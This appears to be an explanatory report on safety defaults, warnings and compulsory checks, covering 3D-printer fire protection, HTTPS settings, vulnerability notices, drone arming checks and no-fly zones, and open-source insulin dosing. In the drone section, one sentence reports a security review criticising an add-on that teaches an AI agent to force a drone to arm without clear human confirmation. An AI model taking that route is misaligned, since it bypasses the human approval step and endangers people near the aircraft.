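In 2018 OctoPrint's author described a "constant flow" of social media posts about A8s catching fire. Kerry Stevenson, who writes for Fabbaloo, describes an A8 that caught fire and ignited hairspray, which people use to make prints stick to the bed. The fire spread to a store of magician's flash paper and burned the house down, and someone died from inhaling smoke. Stevenson tells this from memory, without a name, date or place, and does not say which part of the printer failed, so the death should not be counted as one caused by a missing setting.

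These accounts can't be used to estimate a rate of fires per printer. They don't give the number of A8s in use, and someone posting about a fire wouldn't know how many other owners had a fire and didn't report it. Many also don't identify the cause, so a count would mix burnt connectors with runaway heaters.

The benefit of the new default is just as hard to measure. Fabbaloo says that long-time owners know thermal runaway well, while many newcomers have never heard of it. Rarer fires would explain this, but manufacturers were also improving the hardware over the same period. An Ultimaker employee commenting on Hackaday's article said that heaters had come loose in some early Ultimaker 2 printers, so the company added a strict check to the firmware and changed its production methods. The later 2+ held its heater more securely, and Ultimaker relaxed the check because it had occasionally stopped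 printers that had nothing wrong with them. If those printers now cause fewer fires, the better mounting may be a bigger reason than the firmware.

### What firmware cannot stop

Some engineers object that nobody should rely on firmware to prevent a fire. The firmware controls the heater through an electronic switch, usually a MOSFET transistor. If the switch fails in the on position, current keeps flowing whatever the firmware does. A contributor to the OctoPrint discussion argued that this single fault can start a fire if the heater is powerful enough, and that the only solution is a second way to cut the power.

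The objection is correct about that fault. Printers can fail in several other ways, though, and Marlin's checks deal with them unevenly:

| Fault | What the sensor reports | Result with Marlin's checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor wire breaks | An impossible temperature | Shutdown |
| Sensor falls out during a print | A falling temperature | Shutdown after about 40 seconds |
| Heater falls out during a print | A falling temperature | Shutdown after about 40 seconds |
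| Sensor hangs just beside the block | Possibly the target temperature | Possibly none |
| Heater switch fails closed | A temperature above the safe range | Marlin detects the fault but cannot cut the power |
| Bed connector overheats | A normal temperature | None |

A Hackaday reader described a temperature sensor that had come loose and hung a millimetre or two from the heater block. The heater glowed red while the firmware reported 180 °C. If 180 °C was the target, a check that compares the reading with the target would not have detected the fault.

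Hackaday's readers pointed out that other household machines, such as coffee machines and laser printers, use hardware for this job: a thermal fuse that permanently breaks the circuit when it gets too hot. A fuse works even when the switch has failed. But another reader replied that a fuse fixed to the block would not have protected John's printer, because the heater had come out of the block. The fuse would have to stay attached to the heater itself.

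A separate computer can also switch off the power supply, and some owners have built such a system. OctoPrint's author declined to add this feature to her program because a computer that relies on the printer's own sensor gets false readings when the sensor falls out, and can't act when it isn't connected. She also worried that people would use the feature as an excuse not to install safe firmware. The contributor who raised the objection replied that it would still be a useful second layer.

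Neither side's argument justifies leaving the firmware check off. The check costs nothing per printer and catches loose sensors and heaters, one of the two main causes of fires that Kantor lists. A fuse or a power cut-off adds protection against a failed switch, but someone has to pay for the part and fit it.

### Who sets a printer's default

Fabbaloo credits the fatal fire and similar incidents with making runaway protection a "de facto standard" among manufacturers. Many listed it on their specification sheets to reassure buyers. Repetier-Firmware's developer expected many vendors to stop users from disabling it, because a printer fire would damage the vendor's reputation. Once every printer had the protection, advertising it gave no advantage, and Fabbaloo says that manufacturers no longer mention it.

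Fabbaloo's claim that all desktop printers of this type now have the protection rests on a journalist's judgement rather than a survey. The article ends with the claim that the feature has kept people safe "since 2015", the year Marlin changed its default. But at the end of 2016, Kantor was still telling A8 owners how to add the protection.

For most buyers, then, the printer's manufacturer set the default. Marlin's change directly protected people who built their own printers or replaced the firmware. It also made the safe choice easier for manufacturers that started from newer code, but they did not have to use that code. Lahteine said in 2018 that printers with the next version of Marlin might not reach shops for a year or more, and that manufacturers could also remove the new warning signal.

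Marlin's design makes the manufacturer's choice unusually hard to change. Once someone has built and installed the firmware with the protection on, no command from a connected computer can turn it off, and Lahteine considers that "as it should be". An owner whose printer lacks the protection also can't switch it on from a menu and has to install different firmware.

Marlin's licence gives the project little control over manufacturers. It requires them to share their changes but lets them ship the firmware with the fire check turned off. According to Marlin, anyone who sells a product with the firmware must provide the source code to users who ask for it. Wanhao's general manager had put the company's code online, which is how the forum user could work out its age.

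## Warnings: what telling users has achieved

A project that leaves safety to its users' settings can still describe the danger in its documentation, show a warning while the tool runs, publish a status that other programs can read, or notify people who are running an unsafe copy. A warning may satisfy a maker's legal duty to warn even if it makes no one safer. Most warnings have had modest effects, and the best results came from one that recipients could not easily ignore.

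### Documentation and online guides

Documentation helps only if people find it and the advice is sound. *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (Simoiu, Nguyen and Durumeric, 2021) examined both the advice and the results for HTTPS, the encrypted connection between a browser and a website. Anyone who sets up a web server must choose which versions of the encryption protocol and which ciphers (methods of scrambling the data) it will accept, and by early 2020 there were six versions and more than 360 ciphers.

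The researchers scanned popular websites in September 2019 to test which combinations of settings each server accepted. They graded 678,000 sites, giving an A for the best settings, B for safe, C for weak and F for severely broken. To collect the advice, they searched Google in four languages, as an administrator might, and found 466 web pages with recommendations in the first three pages of results.

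Much of the advice was out of date. TLS 1.0 appeared in 89 per cent of the recommendations, deprecated ciphers in 55 per cent and insecure ciphers in 28 per cent. Eight per cent of the recommendations would have left a server vulnerable to known attacks, and only 7.3 per cent earned an A. Guides from 2019 or later were no safer than older ones.

The TLS 1.0 figure overstates how bad the advice was. Accepting TLS 1.0 lets old browsers connect, and a site that also accepted newer versions could still earn an A under the researchers' own grading. The 28 per cent with insecure ciphers is a better measure of harmful advice.

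Despite these guides, nearly 90 per cent of the sites earned an A or a B, mainly because large hosting companies had chosen the settings for their customers. A single Cloudflare configuration accounted for 52 per cent of the A grades. Of the sites with a unique combination of settings, which their owners had probably configured by hand, 57 per cent got a C or an F, compared with about 11 per cent of all sites.

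This comparison is not an experiment, and people who run their own servers may have unusual needs, such as supporting very old browsers. But Simoiu and colleagues point out that many of the weak settings did not improve compatibility with any version of a mainstream browser.

Bad guides can't directly explain most of the failures either, because fewer than 1 per cent of sites had exactly the settings that a guide would have produced. Only 1.7 per cent had the exact default settings of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, which is further evidence against the belief that people leave defaults alone. Owners may have combined pieces of advice with old settings and their own changes. Correcting the guides would therefore have helped few sites, while a hosting company could improve thousands by changing one configuration.

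### How OctoPrint warns of a fire risk

A warning on the screen can reach people who would never look for a guide. OctoPrint's *Firmware Check*, a plugin that has come with the program since version 1.3.7, warns owners whose printers appear to lack protection against runaway heating. It works like this:

1. When OctoPrint connects to a printer, it asks the printer to identify its firmware.
2. If the reply includes the line "THERMAL_PROTECTION:0", meaning that the protection is off, OctoPrint shows the warning.
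3. OctoPrint also compares the firmware's name and start-up messages with a list of unsafe versions, and shows the warning if it finds a match.

The warning calls the missing protection "a fire risk" and links to a page of advice. The owner can still print, and can remove the warning by disabling the plugin.

The status line comes from andrivet's change to Marlin, which the project accepted in April 2018. Firmware built before then does not send it. Lahteine asked whether OctoPrint should warn about every printer that failed to confirm its protection. Both andrivet and OctoPrint's author said no, so an older printer gets a warning only if its firmware is on the list. The list has large gaps because many manufacturers' versions identify themselves as "Marlin 1.0", whatever the manufacturer has changed.

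OctoPrint's author expected some manufacturers to turn the protection off but leave the status line in, because that took the least effort. Anycubic seems to have done this with the Mega Zero V2. One owner's printer reported its protection as off. TH3D's test had found the nozzle protected but not the bed, which is consistent with that report because Marlin reports the protection as on only when it covers both.

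### What the fire warning changed

The forum discussion *OctoPrint tells me that my printer's firmware lacks mandatory safety features* records what owners did about the warning. In 2018, one owner of an Anycubic i3 Mega saw the warning, installed Anycubic's latest firmware and asked the company about runaway protection. Anycubic replied that the new version had it turned on. The owner then unplugged the temperature sensor while the nozzle was heating, and the heater stopped. OctoPrint's author accepted this as evidence and agreed to remove the warning for that version. The evidence was weaker than it seemed, because unplugging the sensor triggers Marlin's simpler check for a broken wire and does not test the runaway protection.

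OctoPrint's author was glad that vendors were "apparently now fixing up their firmwares", but her warning may not have been why Anycubic fixed its own. She had learned to recognise the old firmware from a log dated 22 February 2018, and Anycubic built the new version three weeks later, on 15 March. Owners had also been publicising the problem on Facebook.

Voxelab offers somewhat better evidence that the warning had an effect. OctoPrint's author was in contact with the company about its Aquila printer, and the release notes for its August 2021 firmware list a fix for "the thermal runaway issue". But a later part of the discussion shows that owners who installed the fix still got the warning, because Voxelab had not sent the details OctoPrint needed to tell the fixed firmware from the faulty version.

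The plugin made mistakes in both directions:

| Printer | Warning shown? | What the owner or the printer reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anycubic Mega Zero V2 | Yes | The printer reported its protection as off |
| Voxelab Aquila, August 2021 firmware | Yes | The printer reported its protection as on |
| Spark 3D SP1, January 2023 firmware | Yes | The owner tested the printer and found it protected |
| Tronxy X1 with Marlin 1.1.9 | Yes | The nozzle's protection was on, and there was no heated bed to protect |
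| Tronxy X8 | Apparently not | Part of the printer melted |

The Spark printer used modified Voxelab firmware, so it matched the old entry on the list. Its owner, who was new to 3D printing, wrote in *Warning Message pops up for Mandatory Safety* that without OctoPrint he "would never have realised there was such an issue". The warning was false, but it led him to test the printer. An expensive printer could also trigger it. In *THERMAL_PROTECTION disabled on the XL?* (2023), the owner of a Prusa XL wrote that the machine reported its thermal protection as disabled, although he was sure it had some.

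Several people tried to get rid of the warning without fixing the hazard. One Mega Zero owner reinstalled OctoPrint, and another asked whether he could change the 0 in the status line to a 1. The owner of another Anycubic printer, the Chiron, wondered whether to go back to the automatic connection speed, which had produced no warning. Replacing the firmware was much harder. The second Mega Zero owner tried to build his own version, but he had no experience, and the manufacturer had supplied only a compiled file without the settings.

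The fear that owners would settle for weaker protection than safe firmware was also one reason OctoPrint's author refused to add "half measures" such as a power cut-off. She expected people to blame her when the cut-off failed in a case that the firmware would have caught. One user who wanted the feature conceded that at least a few people would probably rely on it as their only protection. Nobody measured whether people would rely on it this way, so her decision rests on a judgement about their behaviour.

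The forum shows that some owners checked or updated their printers, but not how many, or whether they had fewer fires. It can't show how well the warning worked overall, because people who ignored it had no reason to post, and neither did people who quietly replaced their firmware.

### Notices to owners of unsafe systems

Researchers have tested notices more rigorously than other warnings, because they can write to some owners later than others and scan both groups' machines. An early experiment concerned Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that could expose a server's private keys. Nearly three weeks after its disclosure in April 2014, researchers found 588,686 machines still vulnerable. They excluded embedded devices such as routers, which owners often could not fix, and looked up contacts for the rest. They emailed a random half of the contacts on 28 April and the other half on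 7 May.

After eight days, 39.5 per cent of the emailed contacts had fixed at least one machine, compared with 26.8 per cent of those still waiting for the email. The email therefore prompted about 13 in every 100 contacts to act sooner. Most contacts never replied, but many of those fixed machines anyway. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025), a review of such campaigns, lists the result as "57% mitigated". This is the share of contacts who had fixed at least one machine after both groups had been emailed, not the share of machines fixed or the effect of the email.

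Heartbleed was front-page news, and an update fixed it. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) tested notices about less famous problems, including apparently missing firewall rules and industrial control systems open to the internet. They varied the recipient, level of detail and language, and sent nothing to a control group. Detailed emails sent directly to the network's listed contact worked best and had a statistically significant effect. But most contacts did nothing, those who acted often fixed only some of their machines, and reminders made no difference. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos put the best result at 18 per cent.

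Many notices never arrive. In another 2016 campaign, researchers sent 35,832 reports about flaws in web applications, and only 2,064 (5.8 per cent) got through. About 40 per cent of the reports that an owner read led to a fix. *Make notifications great again* describes a similar result for an unsafe setting. Notices about badly configured nameservers, the machines that translate web addresses into numerical ones, increased fixes among the operators they reached. Letting operators see the problem on their own system worked no better than an ordinary message.

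A letter may be harder to overlook than an email, but the evidence does not isolate the effect of the letter from other differences. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos list a 2021 campaign with remediation rates of 76.3 per cent for one set of letters and 33.9 per cent for one set of emails. The letters came from legal researchers and presented the problem as a breach of the law, while the emails came from computer scientists and warned of a privacy issue. The sender or the legal framing could explain much of the gap. Letters also cost more and require a postal address, which a scan of the internet does not provide.

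### Cutting off the connection

An internet provider can identify its customers and do more than write to them. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, worked with a European provider whose customers had cameras and other devices infected with Mirai. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 customers to three groups. Forty received an email, 43 heard nothing for two weeks, and the other 40 received an email and were quarantined, which limited them to 41 approved websites. If quarantined customers tried to visit any other site, they saw a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. They could restore the connection themselves by reporting what they had done on a form, though the provider withdrew this option from customers who kept returning to quarantine.

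The researchers counted a device as clean if their sensors stopped detecting it within 14 days and did not detect it again in the following 21 days. The table shows the results alongside those for Heartbleed.

| Problem | Notice | Fixed with notice | Fixed without notice | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Email | 39.5% | 26.8% | 8 days |
| Mirai | Email | 77% | 74% | 14 days |
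| Mirai | Quarantine and email | 92% | 74% | 14 days |

Quarantine also cut the median length of an infection from 66 hours to 26. Çetin and colleagues found no observable impact from email alone, but with about 40 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the 13 points for Heartbleed. The benefit of quarantine is uncertain too, because the difference from the control group was only just statistically significant (p = 0.036).

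The high cleanup rate among customers who received no warning is specific to Mirai, which disappears when someone restarts the device. An unsafe setting normally survives a restart, so there is no reason to expect the owners of three-quarters of open databases to close them within two weeks without a warning. But restarting does not fully explain the result, because it leaves the device as vulnerable as before. Of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier, only five showed signs of reinfection during the next five months. Yet many customers misunderstood the problem and ran antivirus software on their computers, which could not have cleaned a camera. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation for the low number of reinfections.

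For *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed staff who receive notices at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in eleven countries. Most handled notices routinely, removing the phishing page or malware, but regarded the weakness that had let the attacker in as the customer's responsibility. Hosting fees were low and break-ins happened daily, so investigating each one was not profitable. Response and remediation rates for notices about web vulnerabilities still average 20 to 30 per cent, and these interviews suggest that better-written emails will not raise them much.

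### When a warning works

The evidence favours warnings that are specific, appear while the person is using the tool and stop them from continuing. It is uneven, though, because researchers have seldom tested these features separately.

A specific warning identifies the faulty item and what to do about it. Li and colleagues got their best results by putting the details in the message itself. The Mirai notices could not always name the infected device, because the provider often knew only which household it was in. *Am I Infected?* (2025) cites a survey of 17 people with infected devices, only four of whom completed every step of the clean-up. Clearer wording also has limits. When Çetin and colleagues replaced the provider's technical message with numbered steps, 92 per cent of quarantined customers had clean devices, compared with 88 per cent with the original, a difference that could be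 due to chance.

The effect of a warning's timing is harder to judge, because none of the experiments compared the same message at different moments. A warning plausibly works better when it reaches someone who is already working with the tool and may be able to fix the problem at once. OctoPrint's warning appears when the owner connects the printer, and MongoDB's message about outside connections appears when someone starts the server. An email may arrive when the recipient is busy with something else. OpenClaw has a command that audits its settings, but it helps only owners who think to run it.

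Blocking has the strongest evidence behind it, but the Mirai trial can't show how much of the effect came from quarantined customers being more likely to see the message and how much came from their wanting their internet connection back. Software can create the same incentive, as Marlin did in 2015 when it stopped building firmware from outdated settings files.

Blocking users costs more than sending them a message. Çetin and colleagues doubt that quarantine will spread, because internet providers have little incentive to pay for it. A block also has to be accurate. OctoPrint's warning appeared even for owners of Voxelab printers who had already installed the fix. If OctoPrint had refused to print whenever the warning appeared, it would have stopped these owners too, and they could have disabled the plugin in a minute.

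## Compulsory checks and staged unlocking: drones and insulin dosing

A compulsory check withholds some or all of a tool's functions until the user meets a condition or deliberately removes the check. A default can protect users who never notice it, and a warning lets them carry on, but a compulsory check requires them to act. The internet provider used such a check when it limited customers with infected cameras to 41 websites. Staged unlocking uses a series of checks to make more functions available as users show that they can handle them.

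Drones and insulin-dosing software both rely on compulsory checks, but a stray drone endangers people in other aircraft or on the ground, while an insulin overdose usually harms the person who chose the settings or that person's child.

### What an autopilot checks before take-off

ArduPilot and PX4 are open-source autopilots, firmware that steadies an aircraft and can fly it along a planned route. Betaflight is simpler firmware, popular for small racing drones that a pilot steers by hand. All three require the pilot to "arm" the drone before its motors can spin, and the firmware can block arming.

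ArduPilot's *Pre-Arm Safety Checks* lists more than a hundred reasons for refusing to arm a drone. They include inconsistent motion sensor readings, GPS receivers that report positions 50 metres or more apart, and a battery below the owner's chosen minimum. The pilot's screen shows the first cause in red, and the documentation gives a remedy for most causes. The refusal is specific, comes while the pilot is working with the drone, and blocks the next step. These features seem to make warnings effective.

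All these checks are on by default. An owner can skip any of them by changing one setting, ARMING_SKIPCHK, though ArduPilot advises against this except for tests on a workbench, which are a legitimate reason to skip checks. In *Disabling arming check not working*, a thread on ArduPilot's forum, a user who had removed the propellers tried to arm a drone indoors, where GPS reception was poor. With the checks switched off, the drone armed on version 3.2.1, but on version 3.3.3 it would not arm until the user also turned off the geofence, a virtual boundary that needs a reliable position. The user reported it as a fault that one setting no longer removed every safeguard.

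PX4 will not arm a drone that is uncalibrated, has a sensor error or has a faulty Remote ID unit, which broadcasts the drone's identity and position. Betaflight will not arm if, for example, the throttle is open or the radio signal is missing. According to PX4's *Arm, Disarm, Prearm Configuration*, an owner can set the drone to arm itself at power-up, without a human step, once PX4's checks pass. A security review on ClawHub's *ArduPilot Drone Control* page criticizes an add-on that teaches an AI agent to force a drone to arm without clear human confirmation.

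Nobody appears to have measured how many crashes these checks prevent. Comparing owners who skip them with owners who don't would not show this, because the two groups probably fly differently in other ways. The checks also cover only what the firmware can sense, so they can't detect a cracked propeller or a child standing beside the drone. Most don't test whether the flight is legal.

### Automatic responses in flight

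A failsafe is an action that the autopilot takes automatically when something goes wrong in flight. By default, most of PX4's failsafes first make the drone hover or circle for a few seconds so that the pilot can notice and take over. If the pilot does nothing, the drone returns, lands or does whatever else the owner has chosen. When the radio signal is lost, the drone keeps following the last position of the control sticks for a set time before the failsafe begins, so PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* advises keeping that delay short.

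The table lists PX4's main protections and their usual defaults.

| Protection | Default | How the owner changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to arm with a very low battery | On | Set COM_ARM_BAT_MIN to 0 to disable it |
| Return after losing the control signal | On | Disable it in NAV_RCL_ACT, or exempt a flight mode |
| Return or land on low battery | Off, warning only | Choose an action in COM_LOW_BAT_ACT |
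| Return after a maximum flight time | Off | Set a time in COM_FLT_TIME_MAX |
| Geofence around the take-off point | Off | Set a maximum distance or height |
| Shut down completely on crossing the fence | Off | Select this action and remove a separate lock |
| Disarm after landing | On, after 2 seconds | Set COM_DISARM_LAND to -1 to disable it |

PX4 applies strict checks before takeoff but takes control from a pilot in the air less readily. This makes sense because refusing to take off is nearly always safe, while an unexpected landing may put the drone in a river or on a road. PX4 puts a separate lock on complete shutdown because of its "inherent danger".

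The best response to a lost signal depends on the aircraft. According to the documentation for Cleanflight, the project from which Betaflight grew, the throttle for an emergency descent is off by default, so the drone falls. The documentation recommends finding a setting that lowers the drone at about one metre per second. Betaflight also cuts the motors by default. That may be safer than flying on without a pilot for a small racer a few metres above an empty field, but it would be dangerous for a heavy camera drone over a street.

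A failsafe can also be switched on and still do nothing. PX4 recommends a battery setting that sends the drone home when it has only just enough charge for the journey. This calculation requires the battery's capacity, which is not entered by default. Without it, a drone with an ordinary battery never triggers this failsafe, and PX4 gives no warning. A separate failsafe still responds to the percentage of charge left, but not to the distance home. A compulsory check could prevent this by blocking arming until the owner entered the capacity.

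In PX4 and ArduPilot, the owner or pilot draws the geofence's boundaries. PX4 normally responds only after the drone has crossed the boundary, so its developers have added an optional inner fence that triggers earlier. ArduPilot won't arm if someone has enabled a fence without defining it, but enabling one is optional. An owner can also set the fence to report crossings and do nothing else.

### Who may give the drone orders

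Arming checks test whether a drone is fit to fly, but they do not establish who is controlling it. PX4 and ArduPilot exchange commands with ground stations through the MAVLink protocol. Its second version supports message signing, which is off by default. When signing is on, the sender adds a code computed from a secret key to each message, and the receiver rejects messages without a valid code.

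In March 2026 this default was officially listed as a vulnerability. According to *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), an entry published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, anyone with access to an unsigned link can send any command, including one that opens a command line on the autopilot. The entry gives a severity of 9.8 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 9.3 on a newer one. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) recorded no known exploitation at the time of publication. The high scores reflect what an attacker could do, but the attacker would first have to reach the drone's radio link or network.

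GCVE's copy of the US advisory repeats PX4's recommendation to turn on signing for every link except USB. It also refers manufacturers to a hardening guide. CISA, which issued the advisory, had criticised guides of this kind in 2023 for leaving the work to customers.

As with Ray's token, the hard part is distributing the key. Every ground station and onboard computer that sends commands needs it, and a pilot whose equipment has the wrong key can't control the drone over that link. A compulsory check could require the owner to set a key or declare the link trusted before the drone would arm. People testing on a bench could still choose to go without a key, but manufacturers could no longer ship open links by forgetting about them.

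### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, a Chinese company with closed software, instead decided for its customers where they could fly. Its drones made up more than 96 per cent of those detected in US research for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to DroneXL (2026). A change in DJI's software therefore affects far more flights than one in PX4 or ArduPilot.

DJI introduced geofencing in 2013. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its GPS position with a map and would not fly into restricted airspace. Later versions had several kinds of zone, and in some of them the pilot only received a warning. Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, recorded 258 flights by DJI drones over 19 days in Tampa, Florida, and compared their positions with the zones. A single flight could fall in more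 than one zone.

| Zone | What the software did | Flights detected |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Blocked flight without DJI's permission | 0 |
| Authorization | Blocked flight until the pilot overrode it | 2 |
| Enhanced Warning | Required the pilot to acknowledge a message | 129 |
| Warning | Showed a notice | 227 |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing works only if it restricts flight. AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports* reports the same conclusion from a study of 192 flights in Daytona Beach in 2018. The contrast in Tampa overstates the difference between blocking and warning. The receiver recorded only drones that flew, so the count leaves out anyone who read a warning and went home. Some flights in the warning zones may also have been legal, and most pilots may have had no wish to fly in the restricted zones. Many drones still flew in the warning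 zones, but the figures do not show what share of pilots ignored the warnings.

On 13 January 2025, DJI turned its restricted zones in the United States into Enhanced Warning Zones. DJI (2025) said that pilots would receive the change when they accepted an update in the flight app, and that drone rules had matured since 2013. It had made similar changes in Britain and several European Union countries during 2024. In a second statement, DJI reported "no evidence of increased risk" from the European change, but gave no figures.

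The lock delayed flights that the FAA had already approved. A pilot could get approval to fly near an airport almost instantly through an automated system called LAANC, but then had to wait for DJI's staff to review a separate request. DJI said this also delayed public safety agencies on lifesaving work. Its head of global policy put the number of unlocking requests at more than a million in a year, according to The Watch's *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports*. Those requests came from pilots who already knew about the restrictions. DJI's former policy chief Brendan Schulman, quoted by IDGA, feared that the change would matter most for pilots who were unaware of them.

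### Incidents before and after DJI's change

The FAA publishes reports of drones near airports. The figures below for the first quarters of 2024 and 2025 come from The Debrief, and the rest come from Magill (2026), *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*.

| Quarter | Reported sightings | No-fly zones enforced? |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2019 | 382 | Yes |
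| January to March 2024 | 327 | Yes |
| January to March 2025 | 411 | Until 13 January |
| April to June 2025 | 617 | No |
| July to September 2025 | 532 | No |
| October to December 2025 | 304 | No |
| January to March 2026 | 320 | No |
| April to June 2026 | 601 | No |

Sightings rise in warm weather, so quarters are comparable only with the same quarters of other years. DJI's change may not explain why the first quarter of 2025 had 26 per cent more sightings than the first quarter of 2024, because a year later, with the zones still unenforced, the number had fallen slightly below its 2024 level. The last quarter of 2025 also had fewer sightings than the last quarter of 2019. Publicity about mysterious drones over New Jersey in December 2024 may have caused the increase in early 2025 by making people more likely to report what they saw.

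Sightings are also poor evidence of actual drones. FAA officials told a government watchdog that they could not verify most sightings, according to AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans*. In June 2026, for example, a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet, but an inspection found no damage.

The figure for wildfires is more alarming but just as hard to interpret. *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026), an article for the US Forest Service, reports 218 drone sightings over active fires in 2025, compared with 125 in a seven-year period. Two Los Angeles fires that began before DJI's change accounted for 184 of the 218 sightings. The best-known incident, in which a small drone punched a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane, happened on 9 January, four days before the no-fly zones ended.

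The enforced zones evidently did not prevent that collision, possibly because authorities had only just closed the airspace, and a DJI drone had to be online before take-off to receive a new restriction, as Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* points out. Excluding the two Los Angeles fires, there were 34 sightings in 2025, nearly twice the earlier average of about 18 a year. DJI's change may have contributed to the increase, but so may more drones, more fires near towns or better detection.

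Receivers that pick up Remote ID signals would give a better answer than eyewitnesses. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA, used such receivers before the change. Near the airport in Terre Haute, Indiana, the researchers could match only 121 of 376 flights to a LAANC approval, though some of the others may have had permission by another route. They predicted that removing the restrictions would "likely increase incursions". Counting flights inside the old restricted zones with the same receivers before and after January 2025 would test this prediction. The summary of a follow-up project, ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic (A83_A11L.UAS.122)*, reports many flights above the permitted heights but doesn't include this comparison.

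### When the pilot intends the harm

All these checks are designed for pilots who want a safe flight. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to attack Russian air bases, and the news site 404 Media reported that they ran ArduPilot. The checks help an attacker as much as a farmer surveying a field, because both need a working compass and a charged battery. ArduPilot's developers have a code of conduct that bars them from knowingly helping to turn systems that use it into weapons. They can refuse to answer a question or accept a contribution, but the open-source licence lets anyone use and change the code, including an army that removes a geofence.

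### How open-source insulin dosing limits a dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to supply it themselves. Too much can cause a seizure, unconsciousness or death within hours. But the lowest setting isn't automatically safe, because too little insulin lets glucose rise and can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

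An insulin pump delivers a steady background dose called the basal rate, and a sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes. OpenAPS, AndroidAPS and Loop are open-source programs that connect the two. After each reading, the program predicts future glucose levels and raises or lowers the insulin dose. OpenAPS began on small hobby computers, AndroidAPS runs OpenAPS's dosing method on an Android phone, and Loop runs its own method on an iPhone.

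OpenAPS limits the basal rate it may set to the lowest of three numbers: the pump's maximum, three times the highest rate in the user's daily schedule, and four times the rate scheduled for that hour. If the pump's maximum is 5 units an hour, the highest scheduled rate is 1.2 and the rate for the current hour is 0.8, the three numbers are 5, 3.6 and 3.2. The program then can't go above 3.2 units an hour, however high the glucose reading.

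A separate setting, zero by default, caps the extra insulin that the program may build up in the body beyond the normal basal amount. Until the user raises the cap, the program can cut insulin to prevent a low but can do little about a high. Each change to the basal rate also expires, typically after 30 minutes, so the pump goes back to its normal schedule if the phone dies or loses its connection.

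### The AndroidAPS objectives

AndroidAPS turns these cautious defaults into stages, which it calls objectives. The details have changed between versions, but the order is broadly as follows:

1. The user connects the pump and sensor, learns the controls and passes a multiple-choice test.
2. For about a week, the app only suggests changes, and the user decides whether to make each one.
3. The app begins to act by itself, but for several days it can do little more than reduce insulin to prevent lows.
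4. The user raises the cap, and the app can then respond to high glucose by adding insulin.
5. Over the following weeks, the app unlocks more powerful features, such as frequent small extra doses.

The second stage lets users find mistakes in their settings before the app acts on them. If someone has entered double the correct basal rate, the app will keep suggesting a lower one.

AndroidAPS and Loop both publish source code rather than a finished app, so users normally have to build the program themselves before they can use it. This takes some hours and a willingness to follow long instructions. Anyone who can build AndroidAPS could in principle also edit out the objectives, but they have little reason to, because they would be taking the risk themselves.

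### What the insulin studies found

The main measure in these studies is time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The strongest evidence comes from the CREATE trial in New Zealand, reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). The trial randomly assigned 44 people to a modified version of AndroidAPS and 53 to a pump and sensor without automation. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop Open Source Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) instead followed people who had decided to start using Loop.

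| | CREATE | Loop study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 97, aged 7 to 70 | 558, aged 1 to 71 |
| Duration | 24 weeks | 6 months |
| Time in range with automation | Rose from 61.2% to 71.2% | Rose from 67% to 73% |
| Time in range without automation | Fell from 57.7% to 54.5% | No control group |
| Severe lows | None in either group | 18.7 per 100 person-years |

The adjusted difference between the CREATE groups was 14 percentage points, or more than three extra hours in range each day. The control group then switched to the automated system for a further 24 weeks and reached a similar time in range to the first group, according to results reported in 2023.

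The safety results are less certain. CREATE had no severe lows, in which the person needs someone else's help. But its automated group had only about 20 person-years of use, so the true rate could still be as high as about 15 per 100 person-years. In the Loop study, participants recalled 181 severe lows per 100 person-years in the three months before they began, almost ten times the later rate. Some of that fall may be due to errors in memory, and some to chance, because people are more likely to try a new system after a bad few months.

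The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned against unauthorised dosing systems in May 2019, after one report of a serious overdose. The patient had used unapproved software to convert the sensor's signal into glucose readings. These were repeatedly too high, and an unapproved dosing system responded with too much insulin. Dose limits can make such an overdose smaller, but they don't detect wrong readings that are plausible, much as Marlin's check can miss a sensor hanging just beside the heater. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, an app derived from Loop, so it did not object to the community's dosing method as such.

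### Gates, algorithm or motivation?

Automation explains most of the improvement in CREATE. Both groups had volunteered for the same trial and had pumps and sensors, and random assignment should have balanced their motivation. Knowing which treatment they were getting may have affected how carefully people managed their diabetes, but that is unlikely to account for an improvement of three hours a day.

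Motivation probably explains more about who does well outside a trial. The people in the Loop study already had better glucose control than most Americans with type 1 diabetes and had taken the trouble to build the app. People who received the same software ready to use might not have such a low rate of severe events.

There is no direct evidence that the objectives make anyone safer. Loop has no comparable series of stages, and its users still improved. Their gain was smaller than in CREATE, but they had less room to improve, and the studies differed in too many other ways for the gap to show whether the stages helped. The objectives might prevent overdoses in the first weeks by exposing wrong settings, or they might mainly discourage people who would have stopped anyway. Researchers could find out by giving half of a group of new users full automation straight after the test, then comparing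 their early episodes of low blood sugar with those of people who completed every stage.

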